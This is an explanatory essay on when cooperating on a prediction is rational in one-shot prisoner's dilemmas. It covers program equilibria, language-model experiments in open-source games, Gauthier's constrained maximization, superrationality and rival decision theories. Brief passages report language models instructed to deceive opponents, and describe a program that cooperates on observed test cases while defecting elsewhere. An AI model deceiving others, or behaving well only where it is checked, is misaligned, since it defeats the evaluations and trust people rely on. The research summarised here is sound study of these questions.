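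- Your opponent's policy cooperates if the noise is at most 0.8, so it cooperates 80 per cent of the time.

Your average payoff is 1 + 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 2, the same as before. Your cooperation falls by 40 percentage points and your opponent's by 20, half as much. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this is the ratio at which lowering your threshold doesn't change your average payoff. If your opponent's cooperation were worth 3 points to you instead of 2, lowering your threshold would reduce your payoff by 0.2 points.

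The type of noise affects how much cooperation is possible. Under this uniform noise, two players who both choose a threshold of 1 can always cooperate in equilibrium. If the noise is normally distributed, an equilibrium with these payoffs requires both players to choose the same threshold, no higher than the noise's most likely value. The noise falls below that value half the time, so each player cooperates at most half the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in both cases.

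Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also proved a folk theorem. For any outcome, however unequal, that gives each player more than the worst the other can impose, some measure of difference allows an equilibrium with that outcome. More natural measures allow fewer outcomes. If the measure treats the players symmetrically, rates copies as the most similar and meets a further technical condition, then the best equilibrium of a game like the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same payoff. Repeated play and full access to source code do not rule out unfair equilibria in this way.

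They then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In their version of the dilemma, each move is a mathematical function, and the closer a player's function is to a cooperative one, the more that player cooperates. Mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. They trained the two networks alternately, each to score better against the other.

Starting from random settings, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. In all 26 runs, at least one network scored below −5. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is the best reply to a copy of itself. But a random network doesn't reward similarity, so its opponent learns to defect before such a policy can develop.

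In a second set of runs, each network first trained separately, learning to do well in this game by cooperating with copies of itself and defecting against randomly generated opponents. When these networks trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average score was about −2.77, slightly closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection.

The networks learned to cooperate in the practice stage, and networks that skipped it almost never learned to. The later stage rewarded each network only for its own score, so it would have unlearned cooperation completely if defecting had always raised that score. Some cooperation survived because a network that became less cooperative also became less similar to its opponent. This incentive was not strong enough to preserve all of the cooperation, and the networks quickly lost part of what they had learned.

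A different learning method can reduce the need for practice. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues report that Hutter (2020) trained programs with the structure of the ε-grounded FairBot, leaving only a few settings to learn. Ordinary best-reply learning again failed to find cooperation, but methods in which each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns reached mutual cooperation.

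### Knowing part of the opponent's program

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information programs receive about each other, from none to the complete source code. Each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might have submitted. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were certain, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level of caution. With a caution level of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if these programs have a combined probability of at least 80 per cent.

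The players choose from eight programs, including an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector, DupocBot and CupodBot. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, so a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. In this game, a predictor that is equally accurate for both moves would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to make cooperating with it the better choice.

When players have full knowledge of their opponent, the game has fully cooperative equilibria, fully uncooperative ones, and one where both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 games. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot at least a ninth of the time. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, and all of them ended in full cooperation. The unconditional cooperator often survived alongside DupocBot.

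They then reduced the programs' knowledge, on a scale from 0, where a signal reveals nothing about which program the opponent submitted, to 1, where it identifies the program. Cooperation appeared abruptly as knowledge increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when knowledge was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more knowledge. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when signals were based on similar code instead. Programs that required certainty needed complete knowledge.

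These numbers apply to one small set of programs and are not general limits. They also depend on an assumption about proof lengths, an open question that determines the outcome of some pairings. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears when the programs have a lot of information about each other, but there is no single threshold above which it always appears.

A theorem in the same work gives a general condition under which information is useless. Suppose that whatever program you submit, you could replace it with one that makes any move you like and looks the same to your opponent. Your opponent then can't respond to the change, so you might as well defect. If both players can do this, equilibria without random choices produce only the outcomes they produce in the original game. This can happen when your opponent sees only how your program behaves on a set of test cases,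 because you can submit one that cooperates in all of them and defects everywhere else. A signal can therefore reveal a lot about a program without helping to predict its move in the actual game.

### Language models: prediction, training and wording

A language model can cooperate without predicting anything, because of its training or how the game is described. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) summarises two results that show the effect of the description. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas once loaded wording is removed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) traced a model's failure to play the equilibrium move to an internal mechanism that the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" switches on and neutral labels switch off. The payoffs are the same under either name, so this cooperation comes from associations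 with the words and not from a forecast of the opponent.

Language models can predict what other programs will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names. Its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent when random strings replaced all the names, so it was relying mainly on the program's logic. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

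These scores are not directly comparable with the threshold of 3/4, because they combine the results for strategies that always cooperate and those that don't, so the difference between a and d can't be calculated from them. The task is also one-sided, because the strategies don't read or predict the model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten matches. Each match was a game of several rounds, and each program could read its opponent's code. Before writing its next program, each copy saw the opponent's previous one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs relied on the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, as the copies settled on variants of tit-for-tat that respond mostly to past moves rather than to the opponent's code.

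The models' instructions also affected the results. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive if it helped. They then calculated which type would spread if higher scores made a type more common. The outcome depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could persist, but in a game about collecting coins on a grid, the models told only to maximise their score took over.

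Another of their experiments comes closer to the copy-checking program. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. In ten games of 20 rounds, pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, they had suggested in the prompt cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that always used that fallback would cooperate in every round without recognising any similarity.

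*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) uses a language model to adjudicate tournaments between strategies that are transparent to each other. Claude Opus 4.6 adjudicated the tournaments, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then judged the same strategies again as a check. This design removes the need for programs that can analyse code, but the outcome depends on how the judge interprets each strategy, so agreement between judges matters.

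A direct test of logical tit-for-tat would use single-round games and keep the model, its instructions and the name of the game the same. The experimenter would change only the opponent's program, so that it cooperates in some trials and defects in others. A model that cooperates in both cases is cooperating unconditionally, and one that defects in both is not acting on its prediction. A model that follows the rule would cooperate only in the first case, even if the experimenter renamed every variable.

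## When cooperating on a prediction is rational in a one-shot game

Logical tit-for-tat differs from always defecting only when you predict that the other player will cooperate. You then cooperate too, and if your prediction is correct, you get 2, although defecting would have got you 3.

A more accurate prediction doesn't remove this cost.

The objection also gives you a reason to doubt the prediction. The other player has the same payoffs and can also reason that it is safe to exploit a predicted cooperator. If they accept that reasoning, they defect, and your prediction of cooperation was wrong. Anyone defending the rule has to explain both why you should give up the extra point and why you could expect the other player to give it up.

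Some defend cooperation in a one-shot game by evaluating the choice of a program or binding policy, and others by evaluating the choice of a character. Still others evaluate the cooperative act itself, but deny that only its causal effects matter.

### Choosing a program

The objection doesn't apply to the programmer, who has already made their choice by the time the program predicts that its opponent will cooperate. They could have written the program to defect at that point, but the opponent's program would then have responded to a defector. Against the ε-grounded FairBot with ε at 0.05, such a program gets 1.10, while one that cooperates gets 2. Choosing the cooperating program requires no new theory of rationality, because the choice of program affects what the opponent's program does.

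People can sometimes bind themselves in a similar way. Two firms might each leave instructions with a lawyer, who reads both sets and carries them out. But if one firm can secretly withdraw its instructions, it can get a payoff of 3, and the other firm has no reason to cooperate.

The economist Ken Binmore replies that arguments of this kind change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has two strategies, and neither strategy can respond to the other player's choice. In a program game, every program is a strategy. Cooperation may be an equilibrium of the program game, but that doesn't make it rational in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore calls the standard analysis trivial and various attempts to refute it fallacious.

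Binmore's point about definitions is correct, but players can't use it to work out which game they are in. Two companies whose software negotiates for them might see the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and conclude that they should defect. If each company's software can read the other's, defecting could leave both companies with 1 when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

### Choosing a disposition

People can't usually submit programs, but others can partly read their characters. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, and so defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people they expect to cooperate, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier concluded that it can be rational to be disposed to follow what McClennen's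 *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* calls "a fair cooperative scheme" instead of maximizing one's utility. Logical tit-for-tat doesn't require fairness, but mutual cooperation in a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma is fair anyway.

Suppose first that everyone's disposition is fully visible. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other, cooperate and get 2 each. Every other pair defects and gets 1 each. If r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population, a constrained maximizer averages 1 + r and a straightforward maximizer averages 1. Constrained maximizers therefore do better as long as there is anyone for them to cooperate with.

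Gauthier thought that real people are only translucent, so they sometimes misjudge each other. He allowed for two kinds of outcome besides mutual defection:

- When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p.
- When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the first mistakenly cooperates and the second defects with probability q.

Mutual cooperation gains a constrained maximizer 1 point over mutual defection, and a defector's exploitation costs them 1 point. Their average payoff is therefore

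1 + rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximizer gains 2 points by exploiting someone, and so averages 1 + 2rq. The constrained maximizer does better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| nearly 1 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 11 |

For example, let p be 0.8 and q be 0.2, a ratio of 4. If half the population are constrained maximizers, their average payoff is 1.3 and everyone else's is 1.2. If only a fifth are, the averages are 1.0 and 1.08. The two dispositions do equally well when a third of the population are constrained maximizers.

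The same formula applies to the FairBot with ε at 0.05. It always cooperates with its copies and cooperates with a constant defector 5 per cent of the time. This makes p/q 20, so r must exceed 1/19, the share above which submitting a FairBot is better than submitting a defector.

Gauthier's calculation leaves out cases where one constrained maximizer cooperates and another fails to recognise the first and defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds this possibility. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it makes little difference, because the two players get 3 and 0, and their average of 1.5 is halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The condition keeps the same form if p is the chance that one constrained maximizer recognises another, whether or not the recognition is mutual.

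Franssen still found Gauthier's argument defective. He wrote that it could be argued to apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The formula takes r as given, which makes sense for one newcomer. But if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices. With p/q at 4, each person does best to be a constrained maximizer if more than a third of the others are, and a straightforward maximizer if fewer are. A population of either type is therefore stable, and the argument doesn't show that rational people would end up in the cooperative one.

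### How well people recognise each other

The formula also depends on how easily defectors can pass for cooperators. If they can imitate cooperators perfectly, q equals p and constrained maximization never has a higher expected payoff than defection.

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, rejects the idea that people reliably reveal their strategic dispositions, which he calls the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. His evidence there is thin. He mentions that Charles Darwin considered and rejected the idea, and points out that newspapers are full of successful deceit. The newspaper stories show that q is above zero, but in an evenly divided population with p at 0.9, Gauthier's argument holds for any q below 0.3.

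Better evidence comes from John Orbell and Robyn Dawes, who studied a prisoner's dilemma that people could decline to play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, players who intended to cooperate did better when they could decline than when they had to play. But they seem to have judged others by their own tendency to cooperate, not by insight into their opponents. Someone who judges this way makes the same prediction about a cooperator as about a defector, so p equals q. Being able to decline instead helped cooperators because they were more willing to play than intending defectors, who tended to expect others to defect.

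People may also cooperate in a one-shot game out of habit. Binmore reports that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the game reminds them of everyday situations in which people meet again and can punish defectors. For example, the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a game about contributing to a common fund among the Orma, a people in East Africa. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as "harambee", the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. The villagers contributed generously, although the game, unlike the custom, had no penalty for refusing.

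Binmore also cites two surveys of experiments on contributing to a common fund, which found that about 90 per cent of subjects ended up contributing nothing. This fits his view that people gradually learn which game they are playing. However, a constrained maximizer who kept meeting defectors and couldn't tell who would cooperate would also stop contributing. So the decline doesn't show that people lack Gauthier's disposition, only that the disposition doesn't sustain cooperation in these conditions.

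### Whether a useful disposition makes its acts rational

Suppose Gauthier's condition holds and you have become a constrained maximizer. You meet another one, recognise them and predict that they will cooperate. You would still get 3 by defecting this once. Gauthier argued that cooperating is still rational, because if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

Derek Parfit denied that an act must be rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. In his example, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. A constrained maximizer might likewise have a useful disposition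 that leads to an irrational act.

Gauthier replied that a theory of rationality should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve the person who uses them. Someone who always deliberates as a straightforward maximizer misses chances to cooperate, and so does worse by their own standard. Gauthier saw no reason to keep maximization as the standard for individual acts once it had failed as a guide to deliberation.

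This reply seems to justify too much. A disposition to take ruinous revenge might be useful because it deters almost everyone. If someone attacks anyway, revenge hurts both sides and achieves nothing, yet it would count as rational because adopting the disposition was rational. Gauthier at first accepted this result for deterrent threats. He later proposed a stricter test, under which you should carry out a plan only if you still expect to do better than if you had never adopted it. Ruinous revenge fails this test because it leaves you worse off than if you had never adopted the disposition. Cooperating with another constrained maximizer passes because you get 2, and you would have got 1 as a straightforward maximizer.

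A defender of defection can ask why that comparison matters, since you can no longer choose never to have adopted the plan. Of the options you still have, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3.

The answer also depends on what a disposition is. If it is a mechanism that you can't override, you have no choice when you act, and the case is the same as submitting a program. If it is a new preference, it changes the payoffs. Suppose you have learned to feel so bad about exploiting a cooperator that the payoff for doing it drops from 3 to 1. Cooperating with a cooperator is still worth 2, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

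Gauthier needed a player who can defect, would gain by defecting, and still has a reason not to. McClennen's "resolute" chooser is meant to be such a player, one who carries out a plan because they have settled on it, without changing their preferences or removing their option to defect. Critics doubt that settling on a plan gives anyone a reason to follow it when another act would leave them better off.

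### When two dispositions depend on each other

Holly Smith raised a different problem, which arises even if it is rational to act on a useful disposition. A constrained maximizer cooperates if they expect the other player to cooperate, so two constrained maximizers face the same regress as two matchers. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-consistent, so recognising each other doesn't guarantee that they cooperate.

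This affects Gauthier's formula, because p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and then cooperate. Suppose that they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time but cooperate in only half of those cases. Then p is 0.4. With q at 0.2, the ratio p/q falls from 4 to 2, which is too low at any r below 1.

Gauthier's defenders can remove the circle by specifying that a player cooperates with anyone who has the same disposition, whatever they expect that person to do. But this rule is close to the copy-checking program, which defects against players who would cooperate for slightly different reasons. Players can also avoid the circle by using Danielson's programs, by having a small chance of cooperating outright, or by searching for a proof of cooperation. These methods answer Smith's objection for players built to use them. A person who has only resolved to cooperate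 with those who will cooperate still needs some further reason to expect cooperation.

### Superrationality

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter used the name superrationality to promote the argument that equally rational players will choose alike and should therefore cooperate. This argument doesn't require the players to read each other.

Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends, whom he invited by letter to play a prisoner's dilemma without communicating. A cooperator would get $3 from every other cooperator and nothing from defectors. A defector would get $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. If everyone cooperated, they would get $57 each, and if everyone defected, they would get $19 each. He hinted at his argument by pointing out that they were all about equally bright.

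Fourteen of them defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a page from an online reference work, swaps the numbers of defectors and cooperators, although the early replies it quotes favoured defecting five to two.

How many of the other players would have to think exactly as you do for Hofstadter's argument to work? Suppose that k of the other 19 are sure to do whatever you do, and that c of the rest will cooperate regardless. Cooperating gets you 3(c + k) dollars and defecting gets you 19 + 4c, so cooperating is better when

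3k > 19 + c.

Even if nobody else cooperates, cooperating is rational only if at least seven other players will make the same choice as you. If six others will cooperate whatever you do, you need nine who will match your choice. Hofstadter's friends had little reason to think they were this alike, since they were clever people who disagreed about the answer.

Binmore compares this kind of argument to what his mother used to ask when he misbehaved, "What if everybody behaved like that?" As a child, he thought the answer was that he was not everybody. He finds the same mistake in Spinoza, who argued that if treachery were rational for one man, it would be rational for all. Two rational players may well reach the same conclusion, but if the correct conclusion is to defect, both will defect.

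Some economists use the idea to describe behaviour without endorsing it. In *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2014) account for behaviour in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma, by modelling players who act as if their expectations of an opponent varied with their own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that real twins cooperate with each other more often than strangers do, but that nobody seems to think they do so by reasoning from their similarity.

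### The prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems

Brams had shown that the prisoner's dilemma has the payoff structure of a symmetrical Newcomb problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two are the same problem. In his version, you and I can each take a box with a thousand dollars in it. If I leave mine, you get a million, and if you leave yours, I get a million. My situation is then as follows:

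1. I can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand.

In Newcomb's problem, the third line is that I get the million if and only if someone predicted that I would leave my thousand. Lewis connected the two versions in steps. The prediction can come after my choice, provided my choice doesn't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process that could have served as one. The best such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of me in a replica of my situation and observes what it does. The replica doesn't have to be perfect, and it could be a computer program or even a pattern of beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice. You are that person, so your leaving your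 thousand takes the place of the prediction.

Lewis also worked out how reliable the replica has to be. Average the chance that it matches me if I take the thousand and the chance that it matches me if I leave it. Leaving the thousand has the higher expected payoff if this average exceeds

(1 + v)/2,

where v is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With v at 0.001, the threshold is 50.05 per cent. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the open box is worth half as much as the closed one, so v is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4, the same as for an imperfect predictor.

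Lewis thought it rational to take the extra thousand in Newcomb's problem however reliable the predictor was, and to defect however alike the two players were, even if they were certain to choose alike. He reasoned that a player either gets the million or doesn't, and the extra thousand is worth having in either case. His argument shows that people who leave the thousand because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with someone sufficiently like them, and that people who defect against a copy should take both boxes.

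According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma differ significantly. One difference is that the prisoner's dilemma has a second person with a decision to make. If that person predicts cooperation, they can gain a point by defecting, whereas a Newcomb predictor has nothing to gain from a false prediction. Lewis's comparison concerns only how one player should choose, given how the other player's move relates to their own.

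### What the decision theories recommend

Decision theories agree that you should choose the act with the best expected payoff, but disagree about how to calculate it. Evidential decision theory treats your act as evidence about what the other player will do, whether or not it affects them. If they cooperate with probability a when you cooperate and d when you defect, the theory recommends cooperating when a − d exceeds 1/2, as with an imperfect predictor.

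Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your act matter. If your act doesn't affect the other player, they are equally likely to cooperate whatever you do, so the dominance argument applies and defecting is rational.

Arbital illustrates the case against evidential decision theory with toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection once thought to make people fond of cats. Petting a healthy cat is worth $1 to you, and being free of the infection is worth $100. You have a 10 per cent chance of being infected, but petting the cat would be a sign of infection and raise your estimate to 20 per cent. By the evidential calculation, petting the cat is worth $81 and not petting it is worth at least $90. But petting a healthy cat can't infect you, so not petting it only loses you $1.

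Cooperating because it is evidence that the other player will cooperate can look like mistaking correlation for influence. Suppose two players tend to choose alike because they grew up in the same village. Choosing to cooperate doesn't change either player's upbringing. An evidential theorist can reply that once you have noticed your own inclination to cooperate, the act gives you no further evidence about the other player. This reply avoids the mistake, but it also removes much of the reason to cooperate with someone who is only roughly similar to you.

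Causal theory also gives an awkward result when the other player is an exact copy of you. Suppose you think your copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The causal calculation values defecting at 2 and cooperating at 1, so you defect. Your copy does too, and you get 1 rather than the 2 you calculated, which anyone who knew you were copies could have predicted.

Logical decision theory, a family that includes functional decision theory, treats your choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in more than one place. You choose the output that leads to the best result, taking account of everywhere the output matters. If your copy runs the same procedure, you get 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, so you cooperate. Whether you have a parasite isn't an output of the procedure, so you pet the cat.

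Evidential and logical decision theory can recommend different actions once you already know what the other player has done. In Arbital's example, a driver finds you lost in the desert and will take you to town only if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver is selfish and very good at detecting lies. Once you are in town, paying gives you no evidence of a better outcome, so you won't pay if you follow evidential or causal theory. A driver who sees that you reason this way leaves you in the desert. A player who follows logical theory pays, because the driver would have left them in the desert if their decision procedure's output were "don't pay".

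The table shows what each theory recommends against different opponents. In the fourth row, the predictor based its move on what you would do after learning that it had cooperated.

| Opponent | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger whose move is unrelated to yours | defect | defect | defect |
| An exact copy of you | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| A reliable predictor who matches your move | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
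| The same predictor, after you learn that it cooperated | defect | defect | cooperate |
| A FairBot that will read the program you submit | submit a cooperator | submit a cooperator | submit a cooperator |

The last row is the only one where all three theories recommend cooperating. The first row also applies to a player who cooperates unconditionally. Logical tit-for-tat cooperates with such a player, but none of the three theories recommends doing so. The theories that favour cooperation do so because the other player's cooperation is linked to yours, and predicting that someone will cooperate isn't enough to establish that link.

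### The argument over who ends up richer

The main argument for logical theory is that its followers do better. Two copies who follow it get 2 each, while two who follow causal theory get 1 each. Causal theorists answer that the comparison is unfair because players in the two pairs faced different opponents. They argue that a player whose opponent was going to cooperate would have got more by defecting, and that getting less when predictors reward bad choices doesn't show that a player chose badly.

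Arbital replies that a predictor of this kind responds only to what you do, not to how you decide, so anyone can get the reward by choosing the act that earns it. Likewise, the driver in the desert wants to be paid and isn't rewarding irrationality. This argument is persuasive for the passenger, but it applies less well to a player of logical tit-for-tat, who is in the driver's position as well as the passenger's. The driver gains by rescuing a passenger who will pay, whereas a player who predicts cooperation and returns it gives up a point. That player needs their own reason to cooperate, such as that the other player is predicting them equally well.

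Arbital also argues that causal theory leads people to work against themselves. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a follower of causal theory would pay $10 for a guard to stop them taking both boxes. After the prediction, they would pay another $10 to send the guard away. A causal theorist can answer that the circumstances have changed, because hiring the guard could influence the prediction and keeping the guard cannot. Each payment was the best choice when it was made, but someone who could keep to the original plan would have saved $20.

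Logical decision theory has unsolved problems too. To compare options, you have to work out what would follow if your procedure gave an output that it doesn't give. For a fixed procedure, this is like asking what would follow if a sum had a different answer. Nobody has a general method for this, but Arbital describes two that work in special cases. One adds the output as a premise and looks for what it implies, which sometimes gives strange results. The other treats the output as a cause in a diagram of causes and effects, but it isn't clear that this works beyond cases where the same procedure runs in two places.

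Making your choice depend on other people's predictions can also expose you to threats. In another of Arbital's examples, each player in a prisoner's dilemma has a third option that costs both of them $100. A clever opponent might use this option against anyone whose policy is anything other than unconditional cooperation. Agents following the versions of logical decision theory written down so far would give in. The theory's supporters think a rational player should refuse, but they have not derived this from the theory.

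### Being alike and being predictable

Two exact copies can have a reason to cooperate without either predicting the other, because the same reasoning leads to both choices. A predictor who is good at judging what you will do can make a move that depends on yours even if they are completely unlike you, as the driver in the desert may be.

If I cooperate because we reason alike, I need to know how similar our reasoning is, but you don't need to know anything about me in particular. If I cooperate because you predict my move, I need to know how accurate you are and what you do with the prediction. Even a perfect prediction gives me no reason to cooperate if you always defect, or always cooperate, regardless of what you predict.

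Logical tit-for-tat is also awkward to apply to a copy of myself, because I can't predict the copy's move without already knowing my own. The argument for cooperating with a copy doesn't need that prediction. It relies only on the fact that we will both make the same choice and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

According to Arbital's account of logical decision theory, you shouldn't defect against someone who you are fairly sure reasons very much as you do. A separate reason not to defect is that the other player is fair-minded and predicts you well. The case closest to logical tit-for-tat is one in which each player predicts the other well and has decided to cooperate if and only if they predict that the other will cooperate. Arbital adds that two followers of logical decision theory may still defect against each other because they know too little about the other player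 or don't trust their own predictions enough.

The payoffs determine how strongly the two players' moves must be correlated for an evidential decision theorist to cooperate. In Arbital's example, both players get 100 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 101 and leaves the other with 0. If the other player cooperates with probability a when you cooperate and d when you defect, the expected value of cooperating is 100a and that of defecting is 1 + 100d. An evidential theorist would therefore cooperate if a − d exceeds 0.01, which requires only very slight evidence that the other player's move goes with yours. A causal theorist would still defect, because defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does.

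### Conditions for cooperating

Cooperating on a prediction is easiest to justify when four conditions hold:

1. The other player's move depends on a prediction of yours.
2. The prediction is reliable enough for the payoffs.
3. You can't depart from what the other player predicted.
4. Both players settle on the same self-consistent outcome.

A program or binding policy needs all four conditions. Constrained maximization relaxes the third, because the player can still defect. It relies instead on the claim that acting on a useful disposition is rational. The argument from similarity replaces the first condition with shared reasoning, and it works only for someone who accepts that a link between the players' choices can matter without being causal.

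| Condition | Two strangers | Two readable programs | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move depends on a prediction | rarely | yes, if each analyses the other | no, but both moves come from the same reasoning |
| Reliable enough | uncertain | yes, if the method suits the opponent | yes |
| No departure | no | yes | neither can depart alone |
| Same outcome | uncertain | yes, if the programs favour cooperation | yes |

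Two anonymous strangers satisfy none of the conditions, so all three decision theories recommend that they defect. If the strangers talk first, each may learn something about the other, but their forecasts still have to distinguish cooperators from defectors well enough that a − d exceeds 1/2. Each can also change their mind after the conversation, which for a causal theorist restores the whole argument for defecting. For a logical theorist, this matters only if it makes the forecast less accurate, since a good forecast already allows for changes of mind.

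Two readable programs can meet every condition, but only if their authors choose suitable methods. Two plain simulators simulate each other endlessly and never return a move, while two copies of CupodBot predict each other reliably but both defect. The authors must also ensure that the programs their opponents read are the ones that will play. If one author can substitute a constant defector at the last moment, the other is in the same position as someone playing against a stranger.

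Two copies always make the same move if they receive the same information and use no private randomness. But if one is told it is player 1 and the other that it is player 2, even that small difference may lead one to cooperate and the other to defect, provided their reasoning uses the number. Without such a difference, evidential and logical decision theorists would have both copies cooperate and get 2 each. Causal decision theorists would have both defect and get 1 each, and would maintain that each copy had chosen correctly.
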